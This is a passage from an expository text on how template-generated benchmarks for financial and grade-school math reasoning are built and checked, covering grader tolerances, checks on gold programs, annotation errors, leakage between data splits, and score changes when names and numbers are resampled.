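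This problem is more serious in one of the printed templates, which asks how much compound interest an investment earns in one to three years at 2% to 8% a year, compounded quarterly. At 4%, $5,000 earns $414.28 in two years. Simple interest, which ignores interest on earlier interest, would be $400. That is 3.4% too low, so the grader accepts it. The grader accepts simple interest for every one-year question, for two-year questions at rates up to about 5.8%, and for three-year questions at rates up to about 3.7%. Since the template draws rates and years evenly, a model that never compounds would be marked right on about 64% of the template's questions. The instructions for the expert reviewers list confusing simple and compound interest as an example of using the wrong formula.

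Xie and colleagues justify the tolerance by analogy with auditing, where deviations below 5% of a figure such as earnings generally count as immaterial. But that standard is about whether a misstatement matters to someone reading the accounts, while a benchmark is supposed to test whether the model used the right method. They also tried other tolerances, and the correlation with expert ratings was 0.64 at 5% and 0.60 at both 1% and 50%. These results come from only 100 responses, so they are weak evidence for any particular value.

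A better reason for leniency is that some gold answers are inexact. One advanced template rounds the interest rate per period to four decimal places before using it. At 3.05% a year with monthly compounding, this changes the monthly rate from 0.254% to 0.25%. Over five years, the code calculates that an opening deposit of $5,000 earns $808, while the exact figure is $823. A grader with a 1% tolerance could reject an exact solution because of this 1.8% difference. It would be better to remove the rounding from the code and tighten the tolerance.

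### Scores in 2025

Xie and colleagues tested 26 models available in 2025. This table gives a selection:

| Model | ChainEval | Correct final answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 67.17 | 80.28% |
| GPT-5 | 66.57 | 82.03% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.34 | 84.66% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.23 | 84.17% |
| Qwen-2.5 Instruct (7B) | 60.35 | 65.41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.22 | 28.97% |
| Qwen-3 (8B) | 43.32 | 32.28% |

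GPT-5-mini leads on ChainEval although GPT-4.1 has more correct answers, because the final answer counts for only a tenth of the score.

DeepSeek-R1's 29% is probably not an accurate measure of its reasoning. Tang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 outperformed DeepSeek-V3, an earlier version of the model in the table, on easy, medium and hard financial problems. On the hard problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.2% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 66.8% when both reasoned in text.

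A more likely explanation is how *FinChain* extracts answers. DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, and the test cut responses off at 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). On the 238 hard problems of Tang and colleagues, it used about 742,000 tokens, or 3,100 per problem on average, so some responses were probably longer than this limit. *FinChain*'s software takes the last number in the text as the final answer, which in a cut-off response could be any number from the unfinished reasoning.

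The step scores support the same explanation. Without the final-answer part, DeepSeek-R1's alignment score is about 54 out of 100, against 63 for DeepSeek-V3.2. R1's steps match the key almost as well as V3.2's, but its final-answer accuracy is 55 percentage points lower. Qwen-3, which also reasons at length by default, also does much worse than the older Qwen-2.5. The 29% therefore probably reflects cut-off responses and answer extraction more than reasoning, though Xie and colleagues don't report how many responses hit the limit. Rerunning the test with a higher limit would settle the question.

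Other scores may be unstable too. GPT-5 got 82.0% of final answers right on the full set but 69.5% on a random subset of 200 questions. The gap is more than four standard errors, too large to be explained by random sampling.

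## How programs are checked against annotated values

Every score described so far depends on the gold program being right. The usual way to test a program is to run it on numbers for which someone has already recorded the answer. If the template comes from a seed question, those are the seed's own numbers. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, write this test as

V(θ_seed) = (True, a)

Here θ_seed is the set of slot values in the original question, and a is its annotated answer. In this version, the gold program V returns whether the slot values are valid, followed by the answer. For the revenue template, θ_seed is (revenue, 2023, 2024, 500, 520). If an analyst has recorded 4.0% for this question, the program has to return (True, 4.0%). It also fails if it returns False, because a program that rejects the original values has a wrong constraint.

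The test takes almost no effort and exposes many simple mistakes. If the annotated value is 4.0%, a program that subtracts in the wrong order returns −4.0%, and one that omits the conversion to a percentage returns 0.04.

### What a single match can hide

A program with the wrong operation can still produce the annotated answer. If a question has the inputs 4 and 2 and the annotated answer 2, both 4 − 2 and 4 ÷ 2 pass. No other pair of positive whole numbers gives the same result for subtraction and division, but small numbers, which are common in grade-school questions, produce many similar coincidences (2 + 2 = 2 × 2, for instance).

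Rounding causes the same problem with larger numbers. If the annual report states only that revenue grew by "4%", a program that divides by the wrong year also passes, because its result of 3.85% rounds to 4%. The mistake would be detectable for a company whose revenue rose from 500 to 800, where the correct growth is 60% and the wrong divisor gives 37.5%.

The result of a check can depend heavily on the row, as a real table printed by Tang and colleagues shows. The table lists a company's cost of revenue in two years and the change, rounded to a whole percentage. The last two columns, added here, show what a correct program and an incorrect one would return.

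| Cost of revenue | 2018 | 2019 | Printed change | Dividing by 2018 (correct) | Dividing by 2019 (wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products | 34,066 | 29,816 | −12% | −12.48% | −14.25% |
| Services | 17,830 | 19,065 | 7% | 6.93% | 6.48% |
| Total | 51,896 | 48,881 | −6% | −5.81% | −6.17% |

A builder who tested the program only on the total row would miss the wrong divisor, because the right and wrong divisors both give results that round to −6%. Testing the program on either of the other rows would reveal the error.

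For a true growth rate g, the correct and incorrect results differ by g²/(1 + g). This gap reaches one percentage point when growth is about 10.5%, and above that the results can't round to the same whole percentage. If the report prints one decimal place, the rounded results always differ once growth exceeds about 3.2%.

Testing on more documents helps less when the documents resemble each other. If growth rates were spread evenly between 0% and 10%, and reports gave whole percentages, the wrong program would match about 69% of reports, and it would match all ten in a set of ten about 2% of the time. A single report with 60% growth would be more informative than those ten. Builders therefore need several documents, unrounded values where available, and inputs that vary in size and direction. For the revenue template, they should include a decline and a gap of several years. The gap would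 also expose the program that divides by the number of years.

These checks miss any mistake that the program and the annotation share. Suppose an annotator looks for total revenue but reads the row for product revenue, which rose from 300 to 330. The annotator enters these values as the inputs and calculates the recorded answer, 10%, from the same two cells. The program also returns 10% and passes, although total revenue grew by 4.0%, because the test doesn't compare either result with the company's report. Catching this mistake requires an annotated value from a separate source, such as a second person or a percentage that the company states in its text.

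### When the recorded answer is wrong

If the recorded answer is wrong, a correct program fails the test. If the builder then edits the program to match that answer, the template will contain the error, and resampling will copy the error into new questions.

Wrong answers are common enough to make checking worthwhile. Tang and colleagues reviewed four publicly available finance datasets and changed 208 of 1,330 questions (15.6%).

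| Dataset | Questions | Answers corrected | Questions clarified | Share changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeFinQA (the Python version of *FINQA*) | 795 | 55 | 58 | 14.2% |
| CodeTAT-QA | 288 | 19 | 9 | 9.7% |
| FinCode | 47 | 6 | 1 | 14.9% |
| FinanceMath | 200 | 15 | 45 | 30.0% |

The reviewers corrected 95 answers, about one in 14. Eight graduate students did most of the reviewing, two per problem, and two people with a professional finance qualification settled disagreements.

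One correction concerns a bond that an investor buys for 89.45 and sells after four years. The recorded yield was 3.77%, but the correct yield is 8.71%. The old program calculated the 6% annual interest on the purchase price instead of on the bond's face value of 100. As printed, however, that program returns 1.99%, which matches neither figure. Running it and comparing the result with the recorded answer would have revealed an error.

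Repairs can also introduce new faults. Another question relied on a table, dated 31 December 2006, of a company's debts by the year they fall due. The question asked for the debt due in 2006, which the table doesn't contain. The repaired question asks for the debt due in 2011, but it also changes the table's date to 2011 and asks for a percentage without saying of what. The answer key is 9.562%, the share of the company's total obligations that fall due in 2011. The program and the answer now agree, but a reader would have to guess what the question means.

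### Using models to find faulty questions

Mirzadeh and colleagues read ten instances of each template by hand, which is enough to catch a fault that affects the whole template but can miss a rarer one. If 5 of a template's 50 instances are faulty, a random sample of ten will miss all five about 31% of the time. They also reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. This check covers all 5,000 questions, so it can catch some of the faults that the sample misses.

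This rule tends to miss wrong answer keys that match a common error, because it catches only faults that make models fail. Suppose the key uses a figure from the wrong year, and two weak models make the same mistake. Both are scored as correct, so the question is not reviewed, and the models that calculated properly lose a mark.

The rule can also raise scores. It sends very hard questions back to reviewers even when nothing is wrong with the questions. If the reviewers simplify or drop some of these, the benchmark becomes easier, specifically for the models that took part.

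This second effect is probably small for grade-school mathematics. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models. Even if each had only a 20% chance of solving a sound question, independently of the others, at least two would solve it 97% of the time. On a benchmark that few models can solve, the same rule would flag many sound questions. Builders could reduce the bias by checking questions with models that aren't part of the evaluation, and by also reviewing a random sample of questions that most models got right.

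### Templates that a language model writes and software tests

Cheng and colleagues automated the whole process. They gave GPT-5 a seed question with its answer and asked for three things: a template, code that draws slot values, and a program that checks the values and computes the answer. Software then put each attempt through a series of gates:

1. The output contains all the required parts.
2. The code compiles in a sandbox, an isolated environment without network access.
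3. The code runs without errors on a small batch of draws.
4. The drawing code finds valid values without discarding nearly everything. It fails if it can't find a single valid set within 300 seconds.
5. With the seed's own numbers, the program returns (True, a).

When an attempt failed, the software sent GPT-5 the reason and let it try again, up to 20 times per seed. A language model then checked the finished questions for contradictions and ambiguous wording, and rejected 3.1% of them. Building templates for all 1,319 GSM8K test questions cost about $100.

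The table shows how many seeds produced a template that passed. AIME is a competition for strong American high-school students, and Beyond-AIME is a harder set in the same style.

| Seed questions | Number | Passed on the first attempt | Passed within 20 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,319 | 1,319 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 63 | 89 |

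For the other 11 Beyond-AIME seeds, the software reused the original question with a phrase such as "Consider this AIME-style task" in front, leaving the numbers and the answer unchanged. It labels these items as fallbacks, so anyone who needs new questions can exclude them.

Repeated attempts also weaken the seed test. If a wrong program has a 2% chance of matching the recorded answer by accident, then 20 independent wrong programs have a 33% chance of producing at least one match. GPT-5 also receives the answer in advance, so it can adjust a program to produce it without using the right method. A second known answer would be especially useful for seeds that needed many attempts.

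Some of Cheng and colleagues' questions have no program. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they made 871 variants from 198 seeds. They kept a variant if a language model gave the expected answer in most of several attempts. They acknowledge that this check is less rigorous. It also favours questions the model can already solve.

### New tasks without a known answer

Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-5 write harder versions of the seed questions. These new tasks have no recorded answers, so the seed test can't be used on them. Instead, the researchers filtered them using GPT-5 as a judge.

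For each new question, the judge sees five proposed answers, one per trial, in random order. Two are the program's answer, and three are altered versions of it, such as a whole number moved up or down by 1 to 9. The question passes if, in at least four of the five trials, the judge correctly accepts the program's answer or rejects an altered one.

A judge that always accepts gets two trials right, and one that always rejects gets three, so no question passes with either. If the program's answer is wrong and the judge rejects all five answers, it gets three right and the question fails. But if it accepts the wrong answer just once and rejects the rest, it gets four right and the faulty question passes. If the judge has a 10% chance of accepting the program's wrong answer in each trial that uses it, and rejects all the altered answers, a faulty question passes 19% of the time. Requiring five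 out of five would cut this to 1%.

Cheng and colleagues chose a threshold of four after PhD students checked 50 AIME variants by hand. At that threshold, the filter accepted one faulty variant and rejected three sound ones. Raising it to five excluded the faulty variant but rejected 14 sound ones. (The paper gives this as 22%, but 14 out of 50 is 28%.) One error in a sample of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. They then applied the same threshold to harder material, where the judge is presumably less reliable.

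On Beyond-AIME, the judge rejected 44.0% of the candidates that had passed the program's own checks. The researchers looked at 50 rejections and found that some of the questions were sound but too difficult for the judge. The filter therefore removes hard questions along with faulty ones. This may partly explain why the "harder" versions of AMO-Bench, an even more difficult set, were easier for most models than the originals.

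Their results raise doubts about how strict the filter is. All 100 Beyond-AIME seeds produced five accepted harder questions each, yet for 11 of those seeds GPT-5 had failed in 20 attempts to write an acceptable template for the original question. This may be because GPT-5 could choose new tasks that are easy to program. But a new task also has no annotated answer to check the program against, and GPT-5 judges the program it wrote. If it misreads the question the same way when writing and judging the program, the error will pass the filter.

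In one printed example, the question has two readings, and rerunning the program would not reveal this because it correctly solves one of them. In the original problem, a line from a corner of a triangle meets another line at a right angle, and the task is to find the product of two sides. The harder version changes the angle to 60° and gives the answer as 600. But lines that cross at 60° also form angles of 120°, and the answer is 600 or 375 depending on which angle lies inside the figure. The original problem avoids this ambiguity because both angles are 90°.

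### Did rewriting remove faults from GSM8K?

Cheng and colleagues report that their rewriting also reduced the share of faulty questions in GSM8K. As a rough measure, they counted the questions that both GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro got wrong. These fell from 2.12% of the original questions (about 28 of 1,319) to 0.76% of the rewritten ones (about 20 of 2,638).

Some of this improvement is probably real. GPT-5 may have reworded ambiguous questions to fit the recorded answers, and 15 of the 16 models tested scored slightly higher on the rewritten set. But the seed test can't have removed wrong answers by rejecting seeds, since all 1,319 programs reproduced the recorded answer on the first attempt. If any of those answers were wrong, GPT-5 either wrote a program to match the error or changed the question to fit it.

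The measure also favours the rewritten set. It counts a question as suspect when two models both fail it, and one of them, GPT-5, also wrote the programs. If GPT-5 misunderstands a question, it may well make the same mistake in the program and in its answer, so the two agree and the question isn't counted. The new numbers may also be easier. The fall therefore shows that fewer questions are failed by both models, but not necessarily that fewer are faulty. A person could find out by reading the 48 or so questions that both models failed.

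### Expert review and the cost of one faulty template

A benchmark with freely sampled numbers has no seed answers to test against, so its builders rely more on human reviewers. Xie and colleagues had ten people review the 290 *FinChain* templates. Seven were graduate students in finance and related subjects, and three worked in the industry. All ten reviewed the same 20 templates to agree on standards, and then each of the remaining 270 went to a single reviewer. For every template they rejected, reviewers had to choose at least one tag from a fixed list, correct the code and explain the change.

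They found 29 incorrect templates, exactly 10% of the total. Some received more than one tag.

| Tag | Templates | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representation | 12 | Wrong units or rounding, such as mixing annual and monthly rates |
| Clarity | 9 | Confusing names or comments in the code, even if the numbers are right |
| Formula choice | 5 | The wrong formula, such as simple interest for compound interest |
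| Mathematics or logic | 3 | A mistake within the right formula, such as multiplying where it divides |
| Robustness | 2 | Failure on extreme inputs, such as division by zero |

Not all of these would have produced wrong answers, since a clarity problem doesn't necessarily affect the numbers. The low count for robustness may reflect the review method more than the quality of the templates. Reviewers saw the code next to a question generated from it, so they could easily miss a fault that appears only for unusual values.

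Most templates had only one reviewer, so there is no way to tell how many faults remain. If reviewers caught 80% of the faulty templates, for example, about seven are still in the benchmark. The published code still contains at least one questionable template, the one that rounds the monthly interest rate too early. This rounding may come from a clean-up before the expert review, when Xie and colleagues adjusted calculations to match the rounded values shown in the solutions. Such adjustments make a solution easier to follow but can make its answer less accurate.

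Each *FinChain* template produces ten test questions, so an error in its formula spoils all ten, whereas an error in a question written by hand spoils only that question. If one template in 290 is wrong, one question in 290 is wrong, however many instances each template produces. Because the error is the same in every instance, a model that calculates correctly loses credit for all the template's questions, and a model that makes the same mistake as the template gets credit for them.

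Correcting a template repairs every question generated from it, provided someone finds the fault. Reviewers should therefore check one question from each template rather than sample questions at random. In a benchmark with 100 templates, 100 questions drawn at random would come from only about 63 of them, while one question from each would cover all 100 with the same amount of reading.

### Three ways a generated program can fail

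In *RePro*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong when a language model writes the programs. They built their own implementation of VarBench, a 2024 method in which a model replaces the numbers in existing questions with slots and writes a function to compute the answer. They describe three kinds of failure.

Some programs don't run, for example because they use a variable they never define, and any test run will reveal this. Others run normally but return a wrong answer. Comparing that answer with a known one can catch the error, subject to the accidents described above.

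The third kind is harder to detect. One generated question states that a week has 8 days of 24 hours and asks how many hours are in the week. A program would return 192, which is the correct product, but a week can't have 8 days. The template would still pass the seed test, because 7 × 24 gives the right answer of 168. The mistake was turning the 7 into a slot. Someone has to check whether each number in a question can be changed.

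Zhou and colleagues note that later checks may remove some of these faulty candidates, so the examples don't show how many reach a finished benchmark. Their overall figures give a better idea. Of the VarBench questions they generated, 95.1% of those based on GSM8K had correct answers, compared with 87.4% of those based on MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

Their own method requires a mathematical proof of each answer. A language model rewrites the question, and other models translate it into Lean, a formal language for mathematics, and search for a proof. Lean then checks the proof mechanically, and the software keeps only questions that pass. This left usable questions for 88.3% of the GSM8K seeds and 59.2% of the MATH seeds. People independently checked 600 of the kept questions and found no wrong answers.

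The proof covers only the formal statement, and a language model judges whether that statement means the same as the English question. The software runs this check three times and requires a match each time, which reduces careless errors but not consistent misreadings. For the ambiguous problem about Emily's apples, Lean could prove either answer, depending on the translation. Proof is therefore most useful for catching calculation mistakes, and people still need to check the wording.

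### When a company's figures disagree

Companies supply the annotated values in their tagged filings. A program can add the lines that a filing lists as parts of a total and compare the sum with the total the company reported. For Apple's operating expenses, the sum matches the reported total.

*FINAUDITING* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from cases where a reported value doesn't match the calculated one. In its opening example, a company reports total cash of $100 million, but the detailed items add up to only $95 million. For questions of this type, a model has to find the reported figure and calculate what it should have been.

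Wang and colleagues collected 4,545 error messages about 372 companies from 2020 to 2024, all produced by the Data Quality Committee, which publishes automatic rules for checking tagged filings. They kept the nine most common types of error, which account for about 60% of the messages, and downloaded 218 of the filings concerned. This gave 1,102 questions, of which 332 involve calculation and the rest concern wrong tags or wrong relationships between items. The labels come from the committee's rules, and GPT-4o-mini only converted the messages into a standard format.

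Because the rules are fixed and public, these labels are easier to trace than one annotator's judgment. But a rule shows only that the numbers are inconsistent, not which of them is wrong. The company with $100 million in cash may have entered the wrong total or left a $5 million item out of the details. The benchmark treats the calculated figure as correct in both cases.

When ordinary templates are built from filings, a mismatch between the program's result and a tagged value is not proof that the program is wrong. The safest response is for a person to check the filing. Agreement isn't conclusive either. If a company records every figure in thousands when it means millions, the parts still add up to the total, even though every figure is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

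## How data are split by source document, and what leakage remains

Even with a correct answer key, a test score can be too high if the model has trained on other questions from the same pages. This is *leakage*, where information about the test reaches the model through its training data. Suppose a training question asks for the percentage change in revenue from 2023 to 2024, with the program `subtract(520, 500), divide(#0, 500)`, and a test question asks how many million dollars revenue rose by. The answer, 20, is the result of the first step in the training program. Even if the model doesn't memorise that number, it has practised finding revenue in this table.

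### How often a random split leaks

*FINQA* has about three questions per page, and Chen and colleagues put about 75% of all questions in the training set. If they had assigned questions at random, each of the two other questions on a test question's page would have had a 25% chance of staying out of training. The chance of both staying out is 0.25², or about 6%. About 94% of test questions would therefore have had at least one training question from the same page. In general, with k questions per page and a share p of all questions in training, the probability is

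1 − (1 − p)^(k − 1).

The number of questions per page varies in practice, but this changes the result only slightly. If half the pages had two questions and half had four, the figure would be 91%. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by using different input reports for each of the three sets, which hold 6,251 questions for training, 883 for validation (checking a model during development) and 1,147 for testing.

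*WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a set of mathematical problems from research papers on wireless communication, originally split its problems individually rather than by paper. As a result, 766 of the 800 test problems (96%) come from papers that also supplied training problems. The other 34 are too few for a useful score, since the standard error would be about 9 percentage points for a model that gets half of them right. A split grouped by paper has since been released, with 3,222 training and 805 test problems, but models trained on the original split have to be retrained before they can be scored on it.

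### Building a source-grouped split

A builder can avoid this by grouping the questions before any training starts:

1. Give every question a group identifier, such as its report, company or textbook chapter.
2. Look for near-duplicates and merge the groups that contain them. If A matches B and B matches C, all three become one group.
3. Shuffle the groups with a recorded random seed.
4. Assign each whole group to whichever set is furthest below its target size, while keeping the mix of difficulty levels similar across sets.
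5. Search for remaining overlaps between the sets and fix any that turn up.
6. Publish each question's group and set, along with the seed.

A common way to find near-duplicates is *Jaccard similarity*, the number of distinct words or phrases that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. It can miss a short text contained in a long one. If a page with 1,000 distinct phrases includes all 200 distinct phrases of a shorter note, the similarity is only 0.2.

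*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of old Polish texts, measures leakage by *containment*, the share of a test document's five-word sequences that occur anywhere in the training set. Of 2,944 test documents, 51 were at least 90% contained in the training data. These included newspaper issues that a library had filed under two identifiers. Their Jaccard similarity was about 0.75, just below the 0.8 cut-off for removing duplicates. *Wieszcz-XIX* moved all 180 test documents with at least 50% containment back to the training set.

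Zheng, Qiao and Huang (2026) took the 420 calculation questions in *TPS-CalcBench*, all about hypersonic flight, from one graduate textbook. They repaired scanning errors and merged questions with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.85, which cut the candidates from 4,560 to about 2,200, mainly because the textbook repeats worked examples. They kept all questions from a chapter in the same set because these share notation, structure and intermediate results. They also balanced four difficulty levels across the sets and recorded the random seed and each question's chapter and set in a file.

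Chapters still overlap because 80 of the 420 questions combine results from several areas of physics. A test question may therefore need the same formula as a training question from another chapter.

*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can apply written rules, such as contract clauses, to cases, rather than do arithmetic. It uses broader groups, putting cases together if they share a source document, involve related operations or have similar content. Zhao, Xu and colleagues assigned the groups to sets before writing any prompts. The 452 cases then gave 904 prompts, and six models wrote 16 responses to each, for a total of 86,784. Splitting these responses at random would have scattered nearly identical items across the sets.

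They also estimate uncertainty by resampling whole groups, because responses within a group, like instances of one template, aren't independent. The test set's 17,280 responses come from only 76 groups.

A builder who expects to add documents later can assign groups to sets by *hashing*, which turns an identifier into a random-looking number that is always the same for that identifier. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) used this in *FactNet* to keep different statements of the same fact in one set. If the identifier is a company's name, next year's annual report joins the company's earlier ones. But hashing alone doesn't balance difficulty across the sets.

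### Repeated figures in successive annual reports

Even when data are split by report, the same numbers can appear in both the training and test sets, because companies reprint earlier figures for comparison. For example, a *FINQA* page from the technology company Garmin lists 2006, 2005 and 2004 side by side. If the company in the running example also prints three years, its 2024 and 2025 reports both contain the 500 and the 520, and a builder could generate the same revenue question and answer from either report. If the 2024 report is in the test set and 75% of reports go into training at random, there is a 75% chance that the 2025 report is in the training set.

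*FINQA* may include the same company in more than one of its training, validation and test sets. Its 2,789 pages come from companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, so many companies probably supply several pages. Chen and colleagues put each report in only one set but don't mention doing the same for companies. Comparing company names across the three sets would show how much they overlap.

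The simplest remedy for leakage is to keep all of a company's documents in the same split. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends splitting at the highest practical level that keeps related examples together, which may be the company, the account or the time period.

Data can also be split by date. *GRAB* (2025), a benchmark for finding topics in the risk sections of US annual filings, uses filings up to 2022 for training, 2023 for validation and 2024–2025 for testing. A date split protects revenue questions that need a newly published number, because a model trained only on reports for 2023 and earlier hasn't seen the 520 in its training set. But a 2024 report with three columns also contains the change from 2022 to 2023, which the 2023 report already showed, so the builder would have to limit test questions to those that use the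 latest year. *GRAB* also removes sentences that occur in more than one set, but this wouldn't catch an old figure in a new sentence or table.

### Keeping templates apart

Splitting the data by company still leaves the same templates in the training and test sets. A model trained on hundreds of percentage-change questions has learned the calculation, so for a new company it only has to find the right two numbers. Splitting by template tests whether the model can work out a calculation it wasn't trained on.

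Google used a template-generated benchmark to evaluate an AI agent that answers questions about places. Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026), in *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent*, built 305 questions from 92 templates, each with a program that computes the answer. One question asks which county in Nebraska is farthest from the landmark Carhenge, and what the median age there was in 2019 (the answer is Richardson County, 47.7). They put 18 templates with 85 questions in a development set and 74 templates with 220 questions in the test set.

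Developers used the development set to choose prompts and check the grading, not to train the model. The split is still useful because a prompt adjusted until it works on farthest-county questions may suit those questions especially well. However, some parts of the test have little variety. The 30 test questions that need four types of tool come from only six templates.

Holding out whole templates can also leave gaps in what a test covers. *FormStruct-Bench* (Ban, Zhu and colleagues, 2027) tests whether models can recover the structure of forms, such as visa applications. Its templates are 70 blank forms, each of which software filled in 100 ways. Of the 70 forms, 49 are for training, 10 for validation and 11 for testing. Government and immigration forms make up 26.5% of the training templates and business forms 16.3%, but the test set has neither. Test forms also have only four to six regions,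 compared with one to eight in training. Ban and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the kinds of form that the test covers.

Some of this loss was avoidable. The test set roughly matches the full collection in difficulty, but not in subject area. Its 11 forms could have included at least one from each of the eight named areas and the leftover category. With so few templates, a builder should check the balance of every important property before fixing the split.

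A template-level split also depends on what counts as the same template. "What was the percentage change in {item}?" and "How fast did {item} grow, in percent?" have different wording but the same program. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the model has been trained on the calculation it is tested on. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) applies a stricter rule to database queries. It replaces table and column names, as well as values, with placeholders and treats queries that are then identical as one template.

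Stricter splitting rules leave fewer groups to divide. For example, most *FINQA* programs have a single step, so grouping those questions by operation alone would produce at most ten groups.

### Separating companies and templates at once

Grouping items by two properties at once can make a useful split impossible. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) studies an AI agent that converts database code from one system to another. In the original split, 72% of the test items shared their correct answer with a training item. Grouping by answer removed this overlap, but grouping by both answer and documentation topic merged 96% of the items into one group.

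The same would happen to a benchmark that asks every template about every company, because each company is linked to every other through the templates they share. A better approach is to hold out some companies and some templates separately. With 100 companies and 50 templates, holding out 20 companies and 10 templates divides the 5,000 questions like this:

| | 40 training templates | 10 held-out templates |
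| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 training companies | 3,200 for training | 800 for testing |
| 20 held-out companies | 800 for testing | 200 for testing |

The three test sets measure how well the model handles new companies, new calculations, and both together. Holding them out reduces the training set to 64% of the questions.

### How much scores fall

The clearest comparisons of splits come from *text-to-SQL*, the task of translating a question into a query in SQL, a standard database language. The query plays the same role as a gold program.

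*Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018) splits several datasets in two ways. The question split assigns each question separately, so the same SQL query can appear in training and testing with different names and wording. The query split replaces the names with placeholders and keeps all questions with the same query in one set.

They also built a baseline that picks a query pattern from the training set and fills the gaps with words from the question, so it cannot produce a new pattern. The table compares it with a neural model that generates queries itself and can copy words from the question.

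| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Baseline, question split | Baseline, query split | Neural model, question split | Neural model, query split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advising (university courses) | 21.7 | 80% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 95% | 0% | 100% | 4% |
| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 46% | 0% | 51% | 32% |
| Scholar (publications) | 4.2 | 52% | 0% | 59% | 5% |
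| GeoQuery (US geography) | 3.6 | 57% | 0% | 71% | 20% |
| Academic (publications) | 1.1 | 0% | 0% | 81% | 74% |

The baseline scored 80% on Advising's question split even though it can't write new queries, so a high score on a question split doesn't require that ability. The neural model had a similar weakness. On Advising's query split, it got 5 of 705 questions right, and for 675 it produced a query that was identical, except for the names, to a different one in the dataset. Academic has almost as many queries as questions, so its question split was close to a query split, and the score fell by only 7 points between the two.

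In *CSS*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on data generated from templates. They wrote 434 templates for questions about medical databases, generated ten instances of each, and paid people to reword the questions. They split the same 4,340 questions 80/10/10, once at random and once by template. With the random split, the chance that none of the nine other questions from a test question's template are in training is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The scores below are the share of test queries with the correct structure, ignoring values such as names and dates.

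| Model | Random split | Template-level split | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RATSQL | 89.0% | 58.9% | 30.1 points |
| LGESQL | 90.8% | 58.5% | 32.3 points |
| PICARD | 70.3% | 49.8% | 20.5 points |

PICARD's result on the random split is doubtful. It scored 93.8% on the validation questions but 70.3% on the test questions. Each set is a random sample of about 434 questions, so a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and one of the figures may be wrong.

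The other two differences are more convincing. The template-level test set has only about 43 templates, so its standard error could be as high as 7.5 points, but the scores fell by about four times that. People had rewritten the questions, so wording can't fully explain the high scores on the random split. The models seem to have benefited from seeing the same query structures in training.

The random-split score would still be the better estimate of how the system performs in use if hospital staff only ever asked these 434 kinds of question. It is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new kind.

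The evidence on questions that share a source is less direct. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) compares splits for a system that sorts purchases into categories. Trained models that used word features were 0.8 to 8.6 points more accurate when identical item descriptions could appear in both training and testing than when they couldn't. The effect on a benchmark like *FINQA* could be smaller or larger, because questions on one page of an annual report usually aren't identical, but they share figures and sometimes intermediate results.

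All the text-to-SQL models above learned the task from the dataset's own training examples. A current large model can already write SQL and calculate a percentage change, so the choice of split would probably affect its score less, even after fine-tuning.

### When the split matters little

How the data are split has almost no effect on a model's score if the model never uses the benchmark's training set. Zheng and colleagues tested 13 models on *TPS-CalcBench* without fine-tuning or worked examples, so the chapter groups had little effect on those results. The groups matter for a separate pilot in which the team fine-tuned a model. Models may also have seen the textbook during pretraining, and no split can undo that.

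A model can also use training questions without being fine-tuned on them. Evaluators often put a few solved examples in the prompt, and some systems search the training set for solved questions similar to the current one. If the search finds the percentage-change question about the same company, the prompt will contain both revenue figures and the calculation. Such systems need a source-grouped split as much as fine-tuned models do.

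## What happens to scores when only the names and numbers change

If a model saw a public benchmark during pretraining, no split of the data can undo that, but researchers can look for the effects by resampling the names and numbers in the questions. A model that can solve a kind of problem should score about the same on the new versions, while one that has partly memorised the original questions should score lower.

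Mirzadeh and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2024, using their 100 templates from GSM8K. They arranged the 5,000 instances into 50 sets, each with one new version of every question, and compared models' scores on these sets with their scores on the 100 original questions. They tested 25 models: 21 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and four from OpenAI. Each prompt contained eight solved examples, and the models wrote out their steps before answering. The table shows some of the results.

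| Model | Original questions | New versions, average | Standard deviation across the 50 sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 3.6 points |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 3.0 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 3.4 points |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 2.9 points |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 1.9 points |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 1.6 points |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 1.8 points |

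Scores varied from set to set, with a gap between the best and worst sets of more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original GSM8K questions was above the centre of the distribution of new scores, often by more than one standard deviation. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some GSM8K questions may have leaked into the training data.

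When only the names changed, the original score was close to the centre of the new scores. When only the numbers changed, scores fell further and varied more. Changing both had the largest effect.

Adding clauses lowered scores much more and widened their spread across sets. Gemma2-9b-it, for example, fell from 79.1% to 41.8%. But o1-preview hardly changed. It scored 93.6% with one clause removed, 92.7% on the standard versions, 95.4% with one clause added and 94.0% with two.

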